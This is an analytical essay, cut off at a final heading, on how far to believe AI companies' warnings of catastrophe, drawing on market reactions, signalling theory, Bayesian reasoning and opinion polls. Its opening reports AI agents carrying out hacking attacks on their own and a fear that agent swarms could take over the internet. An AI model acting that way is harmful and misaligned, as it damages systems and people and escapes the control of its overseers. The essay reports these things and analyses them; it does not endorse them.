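In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier developers of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, his warning drew 142 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of this happening in the next decade at over 10%.

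On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of its most powerful models. AI agents had recently carried out hacking attacks on their own. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) reports Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman quickly backed the call, and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk did too. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI had postponed selling its shares to the public until 2027, while Anthropic reportedly kept to its plan for the autumn.

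Markets reopened on Monday 14 September. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported a 1% fall in the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, but the index recovered some of that before the close. The closing figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) show a small fall across the market. Chip companies fell much further and security companies rose sharply, according to 정's *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑* (2026), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*.

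| Index or company | Change at the close, 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −1.67% |
| S&P 500 communication services sector | +2.79% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| CrowdStrike | +13.9% |
| Palo Alto Networks | +13.1% |

Investors treated AI companies differently. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by mid-morning Alphabet had risen almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, though all three build AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, attributed the difference between these companies and Nvidia to who pays for data centres. Nvidia earns money when its customers build more of them. If progress slows, the customers can stop building and collect the income from what they already own, so their profits may rise while Nvidia's sales fall. Luria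 compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which increased its cash flow.

A slowdown could therefore benefit the companies that call for it. It could save a developer a great deal of money on computing, and an agreement between rivals would relieve each of them of the fear of falling behind. But the leaders could also lose their advantage. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, and he noted that China was not slowing. Amodei's call for a slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than it would be if every AI developer stood to lose from one.

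Security shares have not reacted consistently to warnings about AI. News of a dangerous model pushed them down in March, but CrowdStrike reached a record high in September after a more alarming warning. Investors may have decided that more capable AI would mean more attacks to defend against, as Stephens had suggested, or they may have expected a slowdown to protect security companies from AI competitors. The investment bank Evercore ISI expected demand for security and monitoring to continue even if developers slowed down.

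The fall in chip shares is also some evidence of how credible investors found the warning, because they lose money if they misjudge one. If they had all dismissed Amodei's call as publicity, they would have had little reason to sell Nvidia because of it. But they could have sold without finding it very convincing. If a real slowdown would cut the value of chip companies by 30%, investors who thought there was a one in five chance of that would mark the shares down by about 6%, roughly what happened. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was under way, since no developer had announced a halt to training. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS did not expect a drastic slowdown either, but still called the debate a significant new risk for the chip industry. Investors could also have sold because they expected regulation, without believing that AI was about to take over the internet.

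### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic was privately owned in September, so it had no public share price that could react to its chief executive's statements. It went public on 19 November. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion.

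Investors still bought into Anthropic after months of warnings from its own staff, one of whom put the chance of human extinction in the next decade above 10%. Such warnings therefore don't make it impossible for a company to attract investors, but their investment is poor evidence that the warnings raise its price. The business was growing fast, and Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) called optimism about AI the "primary driver" of stock market gains over the previous year. Without the warnings, investors might have paid either more or less for Anthropic.

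Anthropic's share price remained volatile afterwards. Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that the shares fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). On 25 November, Anthropic's shares rose while those of companies that supply AI infrastructure fell, as Deutscher reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026). Investors were again distinguishing between a developer and its suppliers, this time with Anthropic's own shares on the market.

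When a company goes public, the warnings in its prospectus also serve a legal purpose. US law requires the company to describe the main risks there, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to include remote dangers as well as likely ones. A warning of catastrophe helps protect the company from lawsuits whether or not the warning attracts buyers, and investors who have read many lists of risks may not treat it as news.

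### What an event study would need

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate what an announcement did to a share price. They first look at a period before the announcement, often several months, to learn how the share usually moves with the market. From that they predict how it would have moved on the day of the announcement if nothing special had happened. The difference is called the abnormal return:

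abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average daily return apart from the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. Finally, the researchers commonly rule out chance only if the abnormal return is at least about twice the standard deviation of the share's usual unexplained movements.

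A rough calculation for 14 September uses the S&P 500 as the market and ignores α, which is tiny over one day. If chip shares have a β of 1, their abnormal return was −5.86% + 0.48%, or −5.38%. With a β of 2, it was −4.90%. The general fall in the market therefore explains little of the fall in chip shares. The calculation may understate their abnormal loss, because the S&P 500 includes Nvidia and other chip companies, so the market figure already reflects some of the effect. The same method gives an abnormal return of about −3.5% for the security fund on the day of the Mythos leak, when the S&P 500 fell about 1%.

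Chance is harder to rule out. If the unexplained daily movements of chip shares had a standard deviation of 2%, a fall of 5.38% would be very unusual, but with a standard deviation of 3% it would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chip shares had been extremely volatile that summer. In *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*, Vlastelica (2026) reports that the semiconductor index fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, and attributes the turmoil to growing doubts about whether spending on AI would continue. The index lost 6.3% on 1 July alone (Axios, *Why AI and semiconductor stocks stumbled*, 2026), more than it lost after Amodei's essay. Treating each chip company as a separate observation would not help much, because their shares all fell together and for many of the same reasons.

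An event study also works best when there is only one piece of important news. In February Palo Alto Networks published disappointing results in the same week that Anthropic released its code scanner, and Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* attributes part of Palo Alto's fall to those results. On 14 September investors were reacting to a weekend of news that included Amodei's essay, Altman's support for it, OpenAI's delayed flotation and the closure of a major Saudi oil pipeline. The yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% that day, and traders thought the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates on Wednesday. The Nasdaq fell another 0.84% on Tuesday, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributes that fall to interest rates rather than AI.

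However, oil and interest rates do not explain the difference between chip and security shares well, because higher rates tend to hurt both. That Monday, a fund of software and security companies beat a fund of chip companies by 10.7 percentage points, the largest one-day gap on record. The debate about slowing AI is the most plausible cause, but nobody can say how much of the gap came from Amodei's essay, his rivals' support or the prospect of regulation.

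None of this measures what the warning did for Anthropic. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which had both invested in the company, are a poor substitute. By mid-morning Amazon was down about 1.6% and Alphabet was up almost 2%, and both have much larger businesses whose prospects a slowdown would change. Falls in the shares of Nvidia or CrowdStrike show how a warning affects a supplier or a competitor, whose fortunes may move in the opposite direction to the speaker's.

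Since November, a researcher could compare how Anthropic's own shares move on days when it issues warnings and on days when it doesn't. Even with a long series of warnings, the comparison would need care, because the company chooses when to issue them. If it tends to warn just as it finishes a powerful new model, its shares may rise because of the model, and the warnings will seem to raise the share price more than they do.

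## How far a listener should discount a warning from a seller

Most people who hear a warning about AI have no shares to trade and only have to decide how much of it to believe, knowing that the speaker may profit if they do. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and they distinguish warnings that the speaker backs with an expensive act from warnings that consist only of words.

### Costly signals

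Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can recognize able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and abler workers are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less able workers y, in money and effort, but the abler ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

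A less able worker who studied would keep 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. An abler worker would keep 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. If the employer sets the requirement, y*, at 1.5, only the abler workers study, and the diploma identifies them even if the course taught them nothing.

The diploma is informative because it is harder for less able people to earn. If studying were equally hard for both groups, either everyone would study or nobody would. A sacrifice is therefore little evidence of sincerity unless an insincere speaker would lose by making it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) adds that a signal can also work when sending it is equally hard for everyone, as long as only sincere people gain enough to make it worthwhile.

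Withholding a model can meet Spence's condition. A developer that believes its model is dangerous expects a release to bring lawsuits and scandal as well as sales, so it expects to lose less by holding back than a developer that is bluffing. But the signal works only if the developer gives something up. OpenAI was not selling language models in February 2019, so it lost no sales by withholding GPT-2, whereas Anthropic did forgo sales of Mythos. A company that lacked the computing power to serve everyone would also lose little by restricting a model, whether or not the model was dangerous.

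Published principles are easy to fake. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a company's ethical statements can signal ethical intent only if they reliably go with ethical behaviour. Rosenstock adds that a company may not be able to afford expensive signals and still compete.

### Cheap talk

Most AI warnings are essays, interviews and signatures on open letters. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because a false one is as easy to send as a true one. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information without Spence's kind of signalling, and everyday life supports them. For example, a stranger who gives directions usually has no reason to lie.

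*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when a speaker has some reason to mislead a listener. To apply its model to AI, suppose a system's danger is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the developer knows the number. The listener wants to take precautions that match the danger. The developer wants precautions higher by a fixed amount, b, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the precautions taken and the ones it wanted.

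The developer cannot credibly report the exact level of danger. If the listener believed the report, the developer would overstate the danger by b, and a listener who expected this would subtract b. Only a few vague messages are credible, such as "low", "moderate" and "high", each covering a range of danger.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, derive the number of messages. At the border between two ranges, the developer must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would prefer to move the border. With squared losses, this makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length L, then N ranges fill the whole scale when

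NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L has to be positive, so the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With a bias of 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the developer can send three. With a bias of 0.25, it is exactly 1 for two messages, so the developer can send only one message, which conveys nothing because it is the same whatever the truth. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the same result as a set of thresholds, with two messages possible for a bias from 1/12 up to 1/4.

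The ranges widen as the danger increases. With a bias of 0.05, "low" covers danger from 0 to 0.13, "moderate" from 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" everything above that. A speaker who prefers more alarm can therefore be precise about small dangers but only vague about large ones. A company that gains from fear deserves more attention when it says a risk is small than when it says a risk is enormous.

A developer with a small bias still wants a safe system treated as fairly safe. Many critics have in mind a more extreme case, in which AI companies want as much alarm as possible, whatever the truth. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that cheap talk about a single quantity then conveys no information, just as every job applicant would claim the ability that earned the highest wage.

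A seller who wants only to make a sale may still be believable about comparisons. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, gives the example of such a seller with two goods. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer can believe the comparison, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer that wanted to cause alarm of any kind could be honest about whether cyberattacks or biological weapons were the nearer danger, provided that both frightened people equally.

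None of this applies to claims that listeners can check. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove a certain level of skill by playing, but cannot prove that she has no more skill than that, because she could be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, Anthropic could show that Mythos found serious software flaws by presenting them, but no such demonstration could prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

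People also communicate more honestly than the model predicts. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports an experiment in which one player saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message to another, who then chose a number. The receiver earned most by matching the true number. When the sender earned most from a choice 4 higher than the true number, the theory predicted that messages would be worthless. But when senders said "5", the true number averaged 3.25, whereas it would have averaged 5 if the messages had been worthless. The senders exaggerated, but their messages still contained information, and the receivers relied on them more than the theory predicted.

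Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave AI models the sender's role and found that most reported the true number plus their bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it. But nobody knows how large AI companies' bias is, and some listeners doubt that it leads them to overstate the risk.

### A warning in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change a listener's mind. It starts from a prior, the probability that the listener gave to the danger before hearing the speaker. Suppose the prior is 20%. The result then depends on how likely the speaker is to warn if the system is dangerous (d) and if it is safe (s):

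chance of danger after a warning = 0.2d / (0.2d + 0.8s)

The figures below are invented, but they show how much the speaker's incentives matter.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if dangerous | Chance of warning if safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% | 5% |
| Seller who gains from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
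| Seller who pays for warning | 0.4 | 0.04 | 71% | 14% |
| Seller who always warns | 1 | 1 | 20% | (never silent) |

In the second row, 200 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous. The seller who gains from warning warns about 180 of those and 480 of the 800 safe ones. So 180 of the 660 warnings (27%) are correct.

A seller that loses by warning fails to warn about most dangerous systems, so its silence is weak evidence that a system is safe. Its warnings are the most convincing, though, because it rarely raises a false alarm. When a seller gains from warning, a listener can learn more from its silence than from its warnings.

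A seller's self-interest should normally move the listener's estimate of the danger back towards the prior, but not below it. Even if the seller always warns, the probability stays at 20%. A critic who argues that a company profits from a warning has given a good reason to ignore the warning, but no reason to think the system is safe. The listener needs another basis for the 20%, such as tests of the system or the arguments of people who do not sell it. A 20% chance of serious danger may be reason enough to act.

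A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to give it about a safe system than about a dangerous one. That could happen if a company with a disappointing model warned loudly to make it seem powerful, while a company with a dangerous one kept quiet to avoid regulation. But the critics would have to show that companies with weaker systems warn more, and Mythos is a counterexample, since the AI Security Institute's tests supported much of what Anthropic had said about its abilities.

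Listeners can also disagree about how readily a seller raises false alarms. If the seller in the second row warned about 30% of safe systems instead of 60%, its warning would raise the probability to 43%.

### Several sellers with one incentive

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one if the speakers could have been wrong for different reasons. Five independent warnings from sellers like the one in the second row would together raise the probability from 20% to 65%, although each is weak evidence alone. But AI companies compete for the same investors and recruits, so whatever leads one of them to exaggerate may lead the others to do the same.

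Suppose that half the time, for reasons unrelated to the danger, investors reward warnings and every seller warns. The rest of the time, each seller decides independently and warns with probability 0.8 if the system is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. Overall, each seller warns with probability 0.9 if the system is dangerous and 0.6 if it is safe, so a single warning is as reliable as before. But two warnings now raise the probability of danger to only 28%, and five raise it to only 25%, which is less than a single warning would. When all five sellers warn, the most likely explanation is that investors are rewarding warnings. If four warned and the fifth stayed silent, the probability of danger would rise to 94%, because a seller stays silent only when the common incentive is absent.

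The more than 350 signatures on the 2023 extinction statement were clearly not 350 independent pieces of evidence. The executives shared a commercial interest, and many of the academics had read the same arguments. A shared interest or shared reading can lead people to make the same mistake.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) studies a listener who consults two biased experts in turn. It finds that the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. By this reasoning, a listener who has heard a warning from Dario Amodei would learn more from a second warning by Nvidia, whose sales would probably suffer if AI development slowed, than from one by another AI developer.

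### How people discount in practice

Psychologists have tested whether listeners make allowances like these. In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken told participants about a company that was polluting a river and a mayoral candidate who gave a speech in favour of strict environmental measures. Some participants learned that the candidate had past ties to industry, others that he had past ties to environmentalists. They were also told that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and people who depended on tourism. The speech was more persuasive when his background or audience had led participants to expect the opposite view.

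Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, explains that participants distrusted the lawyer for different reasons in the two cases. When his past explained his position, they thought he was sincere but doubted his view of the facts. When his audience explained it, participants thought he was saying what people wanted to hear. Listeners can have both suspicions about an AI executive. Private documents might prove that the executive believes in the danger, but they would not reassure a listener who thinks that years among believers in superintelligence have distorted the executive's judgement.

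Wood cites several earlier experiments with similar results. In one, by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, against his own interest. Speakers may lose less by saying what listeners expect than they gain by surprising them. Wood reports that in a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, speakers who took the expected side lost a little credibility but were as persuasive as speakers the listeners knew nothing about.

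The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, describes how consumers learn to recognize sales tactics. Once people see a remark as a tactic, they interpret it differently and judge the person who made it. A shopper might take a shop assistant's compliment as an attempt to make a sale. Readers learn to see AI warnings this way from articles that call them a sales pitch, whether or not the articles are right. People do not always apply what they have learned. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that when a salesperson's motive was not obvious, busy customers were less likely to suspect it than people who were only watching.

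Telling listeners about a conflict of interest does not ensure that they discount the right amount. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars closely made suggestions. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones:

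| Advisers' pay | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| For high estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more, perhaps because they expected participants to discount their advice or felt that disclosure gave them permission to exaggerate. Participants did discount the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. AI companies' commercial interests are public knowledge, so this result suggests that knowing about those interests may not protect listeners much.

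*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012) found a different kind of discounting among doctors. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying how rigorous each trial was and who had paid for it, and 269 responded. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. The doctors discounted company-funded trials whether they were rigorous or weak. The participants guessing at coins had little to go on except the advice, but the doctors had a description of each trial's methods. Someone who dismisses a well-documented AI warning because a company published it may be making the same mistake as the doctors.

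Discounting can also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. One article, about atomic submarines, was credited either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, trusted sources changed about 23% of opinions and distrusted sources about 7%. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students no longer connected what they had read with its source. Later experiments have found this "sleeper effect" only under some conditions. If it applies to AI, people may remember a warning that a system could be catastrophic after they have forgotten that it came from the system's maker.

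### Whether an AI warning is against interest

A statement against the speaker's interest should be more convincing than most, but people disagree about whether AI companies' warnings qualify. Some listeners expect companies to praise their products, so they are surprised when a chief executive says that AI might kill everyone. Others already believe that AI companies use fear to sell their products, so they expect such warnings. Starting from the same prior and using the figures in the first table, the first group would put the probability of danger at 71% and the second at 27%.

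A seller's warning may alarm customers and invite regulation, which is a reason to believe it, but it may also impress investors and burden smaller rivals, which is a reason to discount it. The discount should also depend on the type of warning. Admitting a defect in a current model is more clearly against the seller's interest than predicting superintelligence is. The slowdown Amodei called for could make a developer lose its lead but also save it money.

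A speaker's interests may also differ from the company's. Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon both seemed to act against their financial interest when Hinton left Google and Coxon left Anthropic shortly before it went public, though leaving can also bring attention. Evan Hubinger, who gave a similar warning, stayed at Anthropic, so his motives are harder for outsiders to judge.

Suppose a listener cannot tell which kind of seller is speaking, and the two kinds are equally common. The seller who gains from warning speaks up much more often, so there is about an 85% chance that a warning comes from that kind. The listener should therefore raise the chance of danger only to 34%, well below the midpoint between 27% and 71%. The cynics are right that most warnings are likely to come from sellers who benefit from them.

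The listener can do better by looking for evidence from someone other than the seller. If a tester as reliable as the disinterested speaker in the table also found the system dangerous, the probability of danger would rise from 34% to 80%. Without the seller's warning, the tester's finding would have put it at 67%.

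## What the public believes about the warnings and those who give them

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies, but most share the fears those people have expressed. On 13–15 September 2026, just after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico. About half thought AI leaders believe their own warnings that AI could kill humanity. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

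About a quarter of the public therefore agrees with critics who call the warnings a sales pitch. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes these critics as "a loud minority". Another 22% of respondents said the risk was very small or zero. Respondents were less divided by politics than they are on many questions in American polls. At least a moderate risk was seen by 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's, although Trump has played down the danger.

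### How the question changes the answer

Other pollsters found similar worries that month. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% of US adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, says that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

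People can express concern in answer to these questions even if they think extinction is unlikely. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it, and "moderate risk" might mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. Fewer people agree when a pollster asks whether extinction is likely. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27% said it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

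| View of the risk | Poll | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 63% |
| At least a significant risk that AI could destroy humanity | Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 37% |
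| Human extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 27% |

The Argument's poll came before the September warnings and covered only registered voters, so question wording may not explain the whole difference. But anyone who says "the public" believes in AI extinction should specify which of these questions people were asked.

Support for policies also depends on how the question is worded. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that most people preferred slowing development to stopping it. Some of the people who supported a pause in the Politico poll would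 probably have chosen a slowdown if Public First had offered that option.

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked about the speed of AI development without mentioning extinction. They interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

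Even if the warnings are meant as advertising, they have not made AI popular. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that describing AI as immensely powerful helps companies raise money but frightens consumers. It cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26% of whom viewed AI positively. But dislike doesn't necessarily reduce sales. A Quinnipiac University poll found in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it got worse. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it, almost the same share as among all Americans. Many people seem to use AI at work or school because it is useful, whatever they think about where it is going.

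### Distrusting the speaker and sharing the fear

Quinnipiac also asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% had a lot of trust and 21% had some, while 29% had little and 45% had none. In total, 74% had little or no trust, and 73% were concerned about human survival. Those percentages add up to 147, so at least 47% of Americans must have been in both groups. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 54%.

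In the Politico poll, about half of adults thought the leaders meant their warnings, twice the share who trusted such leaders in Quinnipiac's poll. At least part of this difference is easy to explain, because people can believe that a leader means a warning without trusting that leader in general. A citizen could think that Sam Altman honestly fears AI and still not want him to decide what happens to it. Trust in a company's leader may depend on how the company treats workers, whether it respects privacy, or how much electricity its data centres use, which have little to do with whether the leader is lying about extinction.

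That still leaves the question of where people's belief in the danger comes from, if not from trust in the companies.

#### Fear that was already there

Many people were afraid of AI well before September 2026. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the words of that May's extinction statement, and 70% agreed (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, commissioned the poll, and it is easy to agree that reducing a harm should be a priority. But polls without such wording also showed fear. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that 36% of US voters saw AI as "a big threat" and 35% as "concerning", while 8% found it exciting. The Rutgers surveys also found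 that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, a month before Amodei's essay.

The September warnings seem to have changed general attitudes very little. Quinnipiac found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. That question is about daily life rather than extinction, though, so the warnings could have made people more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their view of everyday AI. Testing this would require asking the same question about catastrophe before and after 12 September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July the same core questions about AI. A third round would help show what the autumn's news changed.

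Films are one source of the older fear. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *Terminator*, though his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. The *Terminator* series began in 1984, so companies that warn of rogue AI are repeating a story their audience has known for decades, which makes the warning easy to understand but also easy to dismiss as science fiction.

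The polls show that the September warnings didn't create the public's fear of AI, but a decade of such warnings from the companies may have contributed to it. Altman and Amodei had already been warning for years by 2026, and even the 2023 poll used a sentence they had signed.

#### Other people's warnings

People may also believe the warning because they heard it from someone with nothing to sell. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans preferred that scientific bodies and regulators, rather than AI companies, make decisions about advanced AI. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it has an interest in that result. But Quinnipiac later found a similar attitude, with 86% of adults supporting independent safety standards for AI companies even if that slowed development.

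Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how an audience's estimates of AI risk changed after hearing a speaker from outside the industry. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers Kestin and Soares could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

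Newcomers were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. The audience was unusual, since people who go to a talk about extinction are likely to take it seriously already. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with the speaker. Soares does not sell AI, but he had a book to promote and helped write the study.

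Independent scientists also start with a disadvantage. In a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus*, researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center compared how Americans rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. People rated AI scientists lower than the others, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence and worried about the unintended consequences of their work. Opinion of AI scientists was less divided along party lines than opinion of climate scientists.

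This kind of distrust does not necessarily make warnings less believable, and it may do more damage to reassurances. People who think AI scientists are careless will find it plausible that those scientists have built something dangerous, but they have little reason to believe a laboratory that says its new model is safe.

#### Warnings as admissions

A warning may also convince people because it comes from the manufacturer. An AI executive who says that the product could kill everyone seems to be speaking against the company's interest, so people may believe the warning without trusting the executive in general, just as a jury may believe a defendant's confession. The half of the public who told Public First that the leaders were sincere could be reasoning this way.

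But many people must have other reasons for their fear. If only half of adults think the leaders believe their warnings and 63% see at least a moderate risk, then at least 13% see the risk without believing the leaders are sincere. If warnings persuade people because they are admissions, those who think the leaders are sincere should also rate the danger higher. A breakdown of the Politico answers by both questions would show whether they do, but not which belief came first, since someone who already fears AI will find it easier to believe that an executive fears it too.

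#### Distrust as a reason for fear

People may also fear AI partly because they distrust the companies. When Quinnipiac asked adults which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. For the larger group, the character of the people in charge is part of the danger. In 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

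If a seller controls the dangerous product it warns about, learning that the seller is greedy or reckless is a reason for listeners to raise the estimate of danger they held before the warning, not just return to it. A critic who persuades the public that AI executives would say anything for money may therefore make people trust the warnings less and fear the companies more.

Of these explanations, prior fear has the most direct support, since polls recorded it before the autumn. But the explanations could all be true at once. To tell their effects apart, researchers have to control what people hear and who says it.

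### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of the 2023 extinction statement thought that talk of distant catastrophe would distract from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

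This is good evidence that people can worry more about extinction from AI without worrying less about its other risks. The samples were large, and Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so differences between the groups came from the headlines rather than from the kind of people who read such stories. The AP-NORC poll fits their result, with about eight in ten adults saying it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many saying the same of protecting workers.

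However, some versions of the distraction argument concern journalists and legislators rather than ordinary readers. Newspapers and parliaments can cover only so many topics. If an editor replaces an article about faulty facial recognition with one about superintelligence, readers don't get the chance to worry about both. Reading a few headlines in an experiment also differs from years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi's results are therefore much stronger evidence against the claim about individual readers than against the claim about public debate as a whole.

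### Which warnings persuade people to act

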